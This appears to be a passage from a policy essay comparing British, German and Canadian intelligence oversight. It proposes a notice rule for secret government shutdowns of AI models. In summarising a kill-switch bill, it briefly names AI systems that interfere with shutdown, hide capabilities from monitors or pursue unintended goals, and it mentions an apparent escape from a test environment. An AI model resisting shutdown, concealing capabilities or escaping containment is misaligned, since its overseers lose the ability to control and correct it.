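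Section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a secretary of state, usually the foreign secretary, authorize acts abroad that would otherwise be crimes or civil wrongs under British law. The minister does not need a judicial commissioner's approval, but must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for an intelligence agency's work and that their likely consequences are reasonable. An authorization can cover one act, a class of acts or a whole operation, and lasts six months unless the minister renews it. It can also protect an officer in England who attacks a computer overseas. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the judicial commissioners, reviews how the agencies use these authorizations after the minister has signed them.

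British legislators may hear nothing while a secret operation is under way. The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament, whom the prime minister nominates after consulting the leader of the opposition. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* allows the committee to consider an operation in only three situations: when the prime minister and the committee agree that it is over and of significant national interest, when the prime minister asks the committee to look at it, or when the government volunteers information. In the third situation, the committee can study what it receives but has no statutory right to demand more. Even when it does have that right, a secretary of state can refuse on national security grounds.

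The prime minister also controls what the committee publishes. The committee must send every report to the prime minister first and remove anything the prime minister considers harmful to the agencies' work, though it must say when it has done so. This review can also delay a report. According to the Institute for Government, a British research organization, a report on Russian interference was due in March 2019 but came out only after that December's general election. The institute thinks the committee's conclusions, rather than any danger to security, seem to have caused the delay.

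The Intelligence and Security Committee took on a different role after the House of Commons demanded government papers in February 2026. It agreed with the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government business, on how it would consider sensitive documents. The committee's *Press Notice* (2026) says that it examined one proposed redaction on March 5 and directed the government to make it. Legislators can evidently judge a claim of secrecy without making the secret public, but this arrangement covered only the papers the Commons had demanded.

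### What British files revealed about detainees

The Intelligence and Security Committee's most important investigation concerned Britain's part in the mistreatment of detainees after the September 11 attacks. *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018) estimates that British personnel took part in 2,000 to 3,000 interviews of detainees, mostly held by the United States. The committee found no evidence that British intelligence officers had physically mistreated anyone themselves, but it found two cases in which British personnel were directly involved in mistreatment by others and nine in which British officers had made verbal threats.

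The larger numbers concern what British agencies did with their partners:

| What the committee found in the records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Supplied questions or intelligence after officers knew of mistreatment, suspected it or should have | 232 |
| Received intelligence from detainees whose mistreatment officers knew of or should have suspected | 198 |
| Suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations proposed by others | 28 |
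| Paid for, or offered to help pay for, a rendition | 3 |

Rendition means secretly moving a detainee between countries outside the normal legal process. The committee described the payments for rendition as "simple outsourcing" of conduct that the agencies knew they could not carry out themselves. A similar problem could arise if a government secretly paid a foreign service to sabotage an AI lab. US law at least requires a finding to state whether an outside party will take part.

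The committee found 38 cases from 2002 alone in which officers had witnessed or heard about mistreatment, and the reports had reached the agencies' headquarters. The agencies had described the early reports as isolated incidents, which may have been how they looked to an officer who saw only one. A legislator who heard about one case in a briefing could not have noticed the pattern. The committee noticed it by reviewing 40,000 documents, which took 30,000 hours of staff time.

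The committee then wanted to question officers who had been present, but the prime minister, Theresa May, imposed restrictions that left just four possible witnesses, none of whom could discuss specific cases. The committee therefore ended the inquiry and published what it had, warning that the figures were provisional. Like the US Senate's study of CIA interrogation, the inquiry had to rely heavily on old records, so requiring good records during a secret operation is more valuable than it might seem at the time.

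In response to the British report, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) accepted that the government's earlier conduct had fallen far below the standard it expected, and began reviewing the guidance for officers who deal with detainees held by other countries.

### A committee without enough staff

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can investigate with staff and documents, an advantage over the Gang of Eight that the government has let shrink. The committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) compares the 15.1 full-time posts and £1.84 million budget agreed in 2013 with the nine posts and £1.425 million it received for 2024–25. Meanwhile, the organizations it oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The committee says staff shortages and problems with its remit and governance had at times left it unable to perform its legal duties.

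The Intelligence and Security Committee's staff also work for the Cabinet Office, parts of which the committee oversees. In a May 2025 statement that included the heading "Oversight crisis", the committee accused the Cabinet Office of continued interference. The government had agreed in 2013 that the committee should move out of the Cabinet Office, but it was still there in 2025. Ministers have since promised more money and staff, and the Cabinet Office has agreed to the increase the committee requested, according to a minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). That should help with the workload, though extra staff employed by the Cabinet Office would still not be independent of it.

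The United Kingdom also had no parliamentary intelligence committee between May 30 and December 16, 2024, because of a general election and a delay in appointing new members. If the government had secretly shut down an AI company during that time, it would have had no such committee to notify for up to 200 days. A system that relies on notifying one committee needs someone else to notify when that committee doesn't exist.

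### Germany's commission, council and panel

Germany divides oversight of its intelligence agencies among three bodies. The G10 Commission, named after the article of the constitution that protects private communications, decides whether the agencies may monitor people in Germany. The Independent Control Council approves much of the surveillance that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, directs at foreigners abroad. The Parliamentary Oversight Panel, a small group from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, reviews the agencies' work as a whole.

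The German government must tell the parliamentary oversight panel about the intelligence agencies' general activities and especially important events. The panel can demand files, question staff and visit offices. It can't veto an operation, and the government can withhold information to protect intelligence sources, other people's privacy or the core of its own decision-making. The panel can take a dispute to the Constitutional Court if two-thirds of its members agree.

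Unlike the Gang of Eight, the panel has no seats reserved for opposition leaders. The whole Bundestag elects its members, and in 2025 a majority repeatedly refused to elect candidates from Alternative for Germany, the largest opposition party. Members may have had good security reasons, but the arrangement lets a majority decide which opponents can learn about secret operations. That is a poor feature to copy in a country where the majority might be protecting its own president.

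In 2015 and 2016 the panel investigated the search terms, such as telephone numbers and email addresses, that the BND used to pick out communications. It found that the agency had spied on about 3,300 targets linked to European Union or NATO countries, including allied governments, and that much of this was improper. The panel published its conclusions in 2016, and the Bundestag wrote new rules for foreign surveillance that year.

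The BND had also been using search terms supplied by the American NSA. When the G10 Commission asked to see them, the government refused because the United States had not consented. It instead showed them to a retired judge whom it had appointed as a special investigator. The commission sued. In September 2016 the Constitutional Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the commission should see the list, because the commission wasn't the kind of body that could bring such a claim. The commission's right to information was much less useful because it couldn't go to court to enforce it.

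In May 2020 the same court ruled that the German constitution protects foreigners abroad from surveillance by the German state. It required strong independent oversight, including a body that works like a court, and held that promises of secrecy to foreign partners must not prevent that oversight. In response, Parliament created the Independent Control Council, which started work in 2022. Its approval panel has six members, all former federal judges or federal prosecutors. In an urgent case, one member can give provisional approval.

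The court ruled again in October 2024, this time on cross-border surveillance of cyber threats. It found the existing law partly unconstitutional and gave parliament until the end of 2026 to change it. Among other things, it objected that members of the G10 Commission serve part-time. A panel of volunteers who meet occasionally may be adequate for routine requests, but in an AI emergency someone has to be available when officials call at night.

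A proposed reform would go further than any of these changes. In December 2025 the German press described a government draft that would let the BND carry out sabotage abroad, a big change for an agency whose job is to gather intelligence. The government's National Security Council would first have to declare a special intelligence situation, and two-thirds of the Parliamentary Oversight Panel would reportedly have to agree. US law does not require any group of legislators to approve a covert action. But the German rule would restrain a government only if the governing parties held less than two-thirds of the panel's seats.

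German law requires the Bundestag to approve armed military missions abroad in advance, but in an emergency the government can send soldiers first. In 2015 the Constitutional Court ruled that if such a mission ends before parliament can vote, as an evacuation from Libya had in 2011, the government doesn't need approval afterwards but must promptly give the Bundestag a detailed account of the mission. Although a vote wouldn't change a finished mission, a full account could affect whether parliament trusts the government with the next one.

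### Canada's stricter rule for spying than for sabotage

Canada has the clearest example of the gap between checks on spying and checks on sabotage. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), its electronic spying agency, needs a ministerial authorization for foreign intelligence work that might break Canadian law or intrude on Canadians' privacy. The authorization takes effect only if the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, finds the minister's reasons reasonable. The commissioner has sometimes approved only part of a request. If waiting would defeat the purpose, the minister can issue an emergency authorization lasting up to five days without the commissioner's approval.

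An "active cyber operation", in which CSE disrupts or damages something belonging to a foreign target, doesn't go to the commissioner. The defense minister authorizes it, and the foreign minister must request it or consent. The operation may not deliberately kill or injure anyone, interfere with democracy, or target Canadians or computer infrastructure in Canada. These limits are useful, and the foreign minister may well notice a diplomatic risk that the defense minister missed, but both ministers belong to the same cabinet and answer to the same prime minister.

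The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an expert body outside the government departments, examined these authorizations in its first review of CSE's cyber operations. It concluded that CSE's applications didn't give ministers enough detail to understand the scope of what they were approving. Each authorization covered broad classes of activity, much like an open-ended presidential finding. NSIRA could see the problem because it read the applications, whereas a legislator told only that two ministers had approved an operation might have been reassured.

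Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has a legal right to see any information it considers relevant except cabinet secrets. But in 2022 it reported that the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, had not given it full, independently verifiable access to CSE records. CSE staff often searched for documents on NSIRA's behalf, and reviewers had to trust that the staff had found everything. A false or incomplete claim about an AI model would be hard to catch this way, because the agency that made the claim would also choose the evidence.

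Canada's legislators have less access than NSIRA. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians has security-cleared members from both houses and its own staff, but the prime minister recommends its members and can order it to remove sensitive passages from its reports. A minister can stop it from reviewing an ongoing operation if the minister decides that the review would harm national security. The 2017 law that created the committee prevented members from using parliamentary privilege as a defense if they revealed its secrets in a speech. Members of the US Congress have that protection but seldom use it.

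### Hearing early or reading the file

The British, German and Canadian review bodies usually have the staff and records that the Gang of Eight often lacks, but they become involved later than the Gang of Eight, which normally hears about a covert action early. Apart from Germany's rule on armed missions, none of the three countries generally requires the government to tell legislators about a secret operation before it begins.

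Suppose a government disables a foreign lab's servers because it believes the lab's new model can attack hospitals. A US congressional leader who is told beforehand can ask the president for a delay, but can't easily tell whether the claim is true. A Canadian reviewer who reads the file the following year might discover that the claim came from one informant who had never seen the model. That would be too late to save the servers, but the reviewer can stop ministers from relying on the same informant again.

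An early call to a congressional leader is more useful before a single irreversible attack, provided that the leader knows enough to object. Reviewing the file is probably better for a campaign of many small operations, since a pattern like the one in the British detainee records is visible only when someone compares the cases. The two methods are compatible because the full US intelligence committees already have staff who can examine records later. Problems arise mainly when notice stays limited to congressional leaders for years.

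### Secret orders against a domestic AI company

Britain, Germany and Canada each cover part of the gap that the US covert action statute leaves for domestic companies, mostly through laws unrelated to covert action.

Britain already has one similar power. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, a secretary of state can issue a secret order, called a national security notice, requiring a telecommunications operator to take steps necessary for national security, including steps to deal with an emergency. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice. The law defines an operator broadly enough to include many internet services, and perhaps a company that offers an AI model online. But it is doubtful that a notice could force such a company to shut down its own model.

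A related dispute with Apple suggests that companies can resist secret orders under this law. In early 2025 the press reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted customer data. Apple could challenge the order because it had received it, and did so before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the basic facts of the case secret, but the tribunal refused.

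A newer British proposal might deprive an AI company of that chance. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, describes amendments the government published in August to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A minister could order a data center, hospital or power company to stop using a particular supplier's products, or to disable equipment it had already installed. The government would normally have to announce who had received the order, but it could keep the supplier's name secret and forbid the recipient to discuss the order. It would not have to send the supplier a copy.

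If the supplier were an AI company, it might learn of the order only when customers stopped using its model and wouldn't explain why. It could hardly correct a government mistake about the model if it didn't know the model was under suspicion. As Martin notes, ministers would report to Parliament each year on how many orders they had issued and in which sectors. The totals would show how often ministers used the power, but not whether they had used it wrongly. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports another amendment to the bill on October 19, about investigating AI-related cyber incidents.

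The Intelligence and Security Committee might not see these orders either. Its agreement with the prime minister lists the organizations it oversees, and the government has not updated that list since 2013, apart from adding the military and intelligence hacking unit by letter. The committee gives the example of the Investment Security Unit, which reviews foreign investment for security risks. Scrutiny of that unit falls to another committee, which can't routinely handle classified information. A new office for AI emergencies could be in the same position.

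British legislators have asked for a clearer power to stop dangerous models. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that members of the House of Lords called for emergency shutdown powers. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. Parliament could therefore decide who should be told about a shutdown when it decides who may order one.

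Germany's intelligence overseers would see surveillance of a German AI company, but not necessarily an order from the economics ministry. That ministry can use foreign trade law to restrict a particular transaction or action that endangers the country's security, and the order normally expires after six months. In April 2022 it publicly used this power to put Gazprom Germania, the Russian energy company's German subsidiary, under the temporary control of a German regulator. The case suggests that a government can openly take over an important company within days, although model weights, unlike gas tanks, could easily be copied before the regulator arrives.

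Canada comes closest to a rule for secret action at home. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) can take measures inside the country to reduce a security threat, including destroying equipment or disrupting communications. If a measure would otherwise break Canadian law or limit a constitutional right, CSIS needs a warrant from a Federal Court judge. It must also notify NSIRA, an outside agency, of any threat reduction measure as soon as circumstances permit after taking it. If a foreign spy had copied a stolen model onto a server in Toronto, CSIS could ask a judge for permission to erase it and would have to notify NSIRA afterward.

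That rule covers CSIS, but not every department that might send an AI company a secret letter. Bill C-8, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2025, would let ministers issue secret orders to telecommunications companies about their equipment and services. As introduced, it would require the minister to tell NSIRA and the committee of parliamentarians about a secret order within 90 days. That requirement would not cover an order sent directly to an AI developer unless the developer also counted as a telecommunications company.

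## Drafting a notice rule for secret AI emergency action

For secret orders to AI companies, US law has no equivalent of the 90-day reporting deadline in Canada's Bill C-8. Two hypothetical cases show who would know about a secret emergency action under current law, and when.

### A data center abroad

At noon on a Monday, the president approves a CIA operation to disable a foreign data center that night and hide the US role.

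| Time | If the president follows the ordinary rule | If the president uses every exception |
|---|---|---|
| Moment of decision | The president, advisers, lawyers and the CIA; both intelligence committees before the attack starts | The president, advisers, lawyers and the CIA |
| 48 hours | The same people, who now have a written finding | The same people; the written finding stays inside the executive branch |
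| After a few days | The same people; the committees also know whether the attack worked | The same people |
| 180 days | The same people; the committees can have the records and the legal basis if they ask | Possibly still nobody in Congress |

The last column relies on Charles Cooper's 1986 opinion that a president may delay notice until it no longer endangers the operation. The 180-day review doesn't prevent this delay if the president tells nobody, because under the U.S. Code the 180 days start only when the president gives congressional leaders written reasons for restricting access.

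Giving the job to the military would avoid the need for a finding, but it would suit this president less because the defense committees would hear about the attack sooner.

### A shutdown at home

On the same Monday, acting on a warning from the NSA, the Commerce Department sends an American company a letter requiring a license before any foreigner can use its new model. The company can't check its users' nationality, so it shuts the model down for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. This time officials classify the letter, show it to two executives with security clearances and tell them to keep quiet.

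| Time | If the president follows every notice rule | If the president uses every exception |
|---|---|---|
| Moment of decision | Commerce, the White House, the NSA and two executives | The same people, but an official phones the executives and sends no letter |
| 48 hours | Engineers and customers also see the outage, but not the reason | The same |
| After a few days | Still nobody in Congress, unless the NSA has reported its warning | Nobody in Congress |
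| 180 days | The intelligence committees probably know about the NSA's warning, but perhaps not the order | Possibly still nobody in Congress |

In the first case, a president has to stretch the law to keep Congress uninformed for six months, but in the second, a president can get nearly the same result while obeying every notice rule.

Legislators struggled to get information about the June order even though Anthropic had announced it within hours. If the order had been secret, they would not have known to ask. Four days after the announcement, Senator Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee, said he had not been briefed on the reasoning behind the order (CyberScoop, *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*, 2026). Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce twelve questions, including which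 law the department had used, who had tested the model and whether other models could do the same things (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

### Two proposals about the government's own AI

Ashley Deeks's "AI Determination" would require a presidential signature and prompt notice for high-risk AI that national security agencies use. It would cover tools that could start an armed conflict or use force on their own, and tools that could lead directly to someone's detention or prosecution. It would also cover any tool that poses a significant risk of loss of life, or that could seriously damage diplomatic or military relations if it became public. Deeks returned to the idea in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, adding that Congress should at least require reports on national security AI if it can't agree on a full statute.

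To cover emergency action, the determination would have to describe what the government is doing to a company rather than which tool it is using. The trigger would also need to change, because shutting down an American model could cost its owner a fortune and leave hospitals without software they rely on, even if it killed nobody and offended no ally. The proposal gives affected companies no role, because an agency that deploys its own AI tool usually isn't taking anything from anyone.

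Deeks's proposed limit on influencing Americans would work better for emergency orders than Section 3093, the law it imitates. Section 3093 bans only covert action *intended* to influence American politics or public opinion, while Deeks suggests also forbidding uses of AI with a "high likelihood" of doing so. If Congress applied that wording to emergency orders, officials couldn't defend a false story about a cooling fault by saying that misleading the public was only a side effect.

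Cullen O'Keefe's proposal would bar the executive branch from using AI in designated "Protected Use Cases" unless Congress passed a new law allowing it. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, domestic military deployments and prosecutions as candidates. The president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and the people allowed to use it. Congress would negotiate changes and then vote on an exception to the ban. Congress would approve some things in advance, including testing and most AI built for a single, narrow purpose.

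Congress can't go through all that on the night of an emergency. But it could reverse the ban so that it forbids officials to restrict private AI models without a specific law, and approve a few short, reversible steps in advance. Those steps might include a week's pause but would not include destroying a model's weights.

O'Keefe acknowledges that a gridlocked Congress might not be able to do the job. Gridlock would be worse in an emergency, because a dangerous model would come back online when the pause ended, whereas an agency that wants to install a system would only have to wait. A judge is therefore a better choice than Congress to decide on the first extension, though Congress could still decide whether a restriction should last for months.

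### The bills before Congress

The bill that comes closest to a notice rule is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced it on July 23. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security act only after a "covered incident". These incidents include an AI system interfering with a shutdown, hiding its capabilities from monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Unintended conduct by the system also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

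The secretary would have to send Congress a report "upon an order", explaining the decision, naming the company and listing each action. But the bill sets no deadline in hours or days, names no committee and includes no penalty for failing to report. Leaving "upon" undefined is risky, given the decades of argument over "in a timely fashion".

The terms for the company are more precise. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary then has five days to answer. If the secretary doesn't answer, the request is denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Asking the secretary to reconsider doesn't suspend the order, and defying it for a week could cost the company up to $140 million in fines.

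The bill also requires the company to tell users about the order "to the extent practicable". Officials therefore couldn't keep such a shutdown secret with a gag order alone, unless they persuaded a court that telling users wasn't practicable. This protection applies only when the government uses this bill. The June dispute concerned a way around a model's safeguards, which isn't on the list of incidents, so Commerce could have sent the same letter without owing Congress a report under the bill.

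The list also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. As Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* notes, an escape like the one from OpenAI's test environment apparently wouldn't count, even though the sponsors cited that escape as an example.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let a model's developer decide whether to shut it down, so there would be no government order to report. On September 16, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass the bill quickly, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He worried that it could apply to medical software and proposed a committee to study the subject. The Senate also had a safety bill from Josh Hawley and a proposed ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders. Senators didn't expect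 any of the three proposals to advance, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January will expire.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticize these plans for leaving unclear who may shut down what, and when. A notice rule can't settle all of these questions, but it can require officials to write down their answers each time they act.

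### What should trigger the rule

A duty to notify Congress would work better if it applied whatever law officials used. The Center for American Progress takes this approach in calling for disclosure and court review of restrictions on AI models "regardless of the authority used". A list of laws that trigger notice would be easiest to write, but officials could avoid it by using a law that isn't listed. Within hours of a judge blocking the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic in March, the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, declared the designation still "in full force and effect" under a different statute, Breaking Defense reported.

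Requests are harder to write a rule for than orders. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because the government asked, so a rule that covered only orders would have missed it. But officials and AI companies talk constantly, and a rule that covered every request would produce too many notices for the recipients to read. A reasonable compromise is to count a request as an order if the company accepts it and the public loses access to a model or has to wait for one.

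The duty to give notice should probably cover open action as well as secret action, even though secret action is the problem. The June order became public almost immediately, and Rounds still didn't know the reasons for it. Covering both would also leave officials with nothing to gain from arguing about how secret an action was.

### Who signs, and who hears

The president's signature has the advantages Deeks describes, but a cabinet secretary is easier to reach and easier to hold to account. Congress can question a secretary under oath, and the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Trump v. United States* gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. The rule could let a secretary sign the first order but require the president's signature for any extension.

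The intelligence committees know how to handle secrets, but they don't oversee the Commerce Department. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee handle export controls, so their members are more likely to notice when a letter relies on a strained reading of export law. Notifying the leaders of both kinds of committee makes sense. *The Double Black Box* suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with permanent staff and a national security subcommittee. That would be simpler, though existing chairs would have to give up some of their jurisdiction.

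Each party also needs a lawyer and an engineer present, whether from committee staff or an office like the one O'Keefe proposes. The notice should answer the questions in the June 18 letter, including whether officials first asked the company to fix the problem and what would persuade them to lift the order. Officials who can't answer on the first night should say so, because it is useful to know, for example, that nobody has tested other models.

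### A fixed deadline and the Constitution

With a fixed deadline, everyone can tell whether officials have broken the rule. Officials can send a one-page notice first and check their facts afterward, so they don't need a flexible deadline for that. They already know enough to write the page when they order a shutdown.

Cooper's constitutional objection is that if the Constitution lets the president keep a dangerous foreign operation secret for two weeks, a statute can't require notice within two days. No court has settled the dispute, and a president could plausibly refuse to obey a fixed deadline in the data center case.

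The objection is much weaker when the government shuts down an American company's model. Cooper based his argument on the president's role in foreign relations, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce, including commerce with other countries. The Commerce Department can require an export license only because Congress passed a law allowing it. Congress could have withheld that power, so it can normally attach a reporting deadline to it. A president who relied on constitutional authority instead would have to contend with *Youngstown*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authorization from Congress.

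Government lawyers could still reasonably reply that the evidence for a domestic order may come from a spy abroad, or that the order may be one step in a foreign operation. The first reply justifies leaving the spy's name out of the notice, but not withholding the notice. The second is stronger, particularly if the shutdown would reveal an attack that hasn't happened yet. Even then, the company's executives already know about the shutdown, so it is hard to argue that the Constitution forbids telling a few congressional leaders.

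### What the company may say

In June, Anthropic publicly disputed the government's reasons for the recall. The company denied that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, in a statement quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a gag order would have kept the people who knew the model best from speaking publicly.

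A company should always be free to talk to its lawyers, a judge and the legislators who receive the notice. In most cases it should also be able to tell users that the government required the restriction, without revealing the software flaw or intelligence that prompted it. If investigators are watching a suspected thief inside the company, even this limited disclosure could spoil the investigation, so a judge should be able to delay it.

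*The Double Black Box* counts technology companies among the outsiders who can restrain secret government activity, because they have expertise and infrastructure that agencies need. That gives a company some leverage, but less if it depends on government contracts.

### Judges and the public

When an order takes a company's product off the market, a judge should have to confirm it within days, as with an emergency wiretap, but after hearing from the company. Rozenshtein quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who accepted shortly before the June order that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds "unacceptable risks", with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. A judge can help prevent arbitrary decisions by asking for the test results.

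The public should learn the reasons on a fixed date unless a judge agrees that a particular adversary would still benefit from secrecy. A month is long enough to fix many software flaws, and when it isn't, the government should have to explain why.

### If officials don't give notice

Present law is weakest here. It bans spending on a covert action that has no finding, but not on one that Congress wasn't notified of. Congress could add a ban for missed notice, which might stop a long sabotage campaign but not a letter like Commerce's.

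If officials miss the notice deadline for a domestic order, the best penalty is that the order stops binding the company. O'Keefe suggests something similar for government AI, with approval ending if an agency ignores a required safeguard. This penalty doesn't require a prosecution, and it gives the company a reason to check whether officials met the deadline. But a clerical mistake could put a dangerous model back online, so officials need a few hours to correct an error once someone points it out.

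A notice that leaves out required information should count as no notice. Otherwise officials could satisfy the rule with letters like the Pentagon's about Anthropic. The government's lawyer conceded in court that those letters were defective, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors* reports that officials had produced almost the entire record behind the designation within two days.

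O'Keefe would also impose civil and criminal penalties on employees who willfully used AI without approval, much as the Antideficiency Act does on federal employees who spend money Congress hasn't appropriated. The threat of prosecution worried President George H. W. Bush's advisers in 1989, so it can affect behavior. But the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, its lawyers may have approved withholding notice, and the president can pardon the offender. Personal liability is worth having as a second penalty, mainly because a later administration might enforce it. It should fall on the person who signed the order, not the aide who failed to deliver it.

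### One complete draft

A rule for domestic action might combine these choices as follows.

> 1. This rule applies when a federal official, acting under any law, makes a company stop, slow, restrict or hand over an AI model, or takes any of these steps without the company's help. A request counts as an order if the company accepts it and the public loses access or has to wait for it.
> 2. The head of the department must sign a written order. It must state the legal authority, the evidence, who tested it, the milder steps considered, and what must stay secret, from whom and until what event.
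> 3. Within 24 hours, the department must give the order to the Gang of Eight, the chair and senior minority member of each committee that oversees the department, and one lawyer and one engineer for each party.
> 4. The model's owner must receive a copy and may discuss it with its lawyers, the court and everyone listed in paragraph 3. It may tell users that the government required the restriction, but a judge may forbid this for up to seven days at a time.
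> 5. Officials may take only reversible steps. The order ends after seven days unless the president requests an extension and a judge, after hearing from the owner, grants one of up to 30 days. Officials may not issue a new order on the same facts. No order may last more than 90 days without a new law.
> 6. The department must publish the order within 30 days, with any redactions a judge approves.
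> 7. If a notice is late or incomplete, the order ends 12 hours after the owner or a recipient objects, unless the department corrects the notice first. Knowingly withholding a notice is a crime.

Section 3093 would still govern the attack on the foreign data center. Congress could add a fixed deadline in that case too, but the constitutional objection would be strongest there.

### The shutdown under the draft

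Suppose Commerce sends its secret letter at noon on Monday under this rule.

| Time | Who knows | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday noon | Commerce, the White House, the NSA and the company | The company can call its lawyers and members of Congress |
| Tuesday noon | Twelve legislators and four advisers as well | They can question the evidence and object |
| Wednesday noon | The same people, and users if no judge has forbidden an announcement | Users can switch to other software |
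| The next Monday noon | A judge as well, if the president wants an extension | The judge can end the order |
| 30 days | The public, apart from redacted details | Outside researchers can check the government's claims |
| 180 days | Everyone who read the published order | Nothing more, unless Congress has extended the order by law |

This is far better than present law, under which Congress might know nothing after six months. It still fails in several ways.

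The rule offers little protection on the first day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the June ban also covered cyber defenders at international partners. If a similar order cut off a hospital's security team during an attack, the harm could be done before any legislator read the notice. Requiring notice before the shutdown would help, but it would also delay an urgent shutdown.

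False evidence could go undetected for the whole first week. The engineers can find gaps in a test report, but they can't detect a badly run test if the report makes it look sound. The judge can order the original records, but may not get them in time to understand them.

Officials could also split one action into several. After a judge ended an order against one version of a model, they could restrict a slightly different version and argue that the facts were new. The company would have to return to court while its customers left. A judge could treat the two orders as one, but only after another hearing.

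The hardest problem is an unrecorded phone call. For example, an official might tell a chief executive that the government would appreciate a quiet withdrawal, and mention a contract due for renewal. The executive agrees and blames the withdrawal on a technical fault. The draft covers this request, but the official doesn't want to report it and the executive is afraid to. The order can't lapse, because the company is choosing to obey, and no judge will hear about it unless someone sues. Protecting whistleblowers at the company and the agency would improve the odds that Congress finds out, though that might take months.

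A president could also refuse to follow the rule by claiming that the Constitution overrides it, as George W. Bush did with FISA. The company would then have to decide whether to disobey a president who says lives are at risk. It would have a good case under the statute and could take it to a judge and to Congress, but only if its executives were willing to oppose the president.
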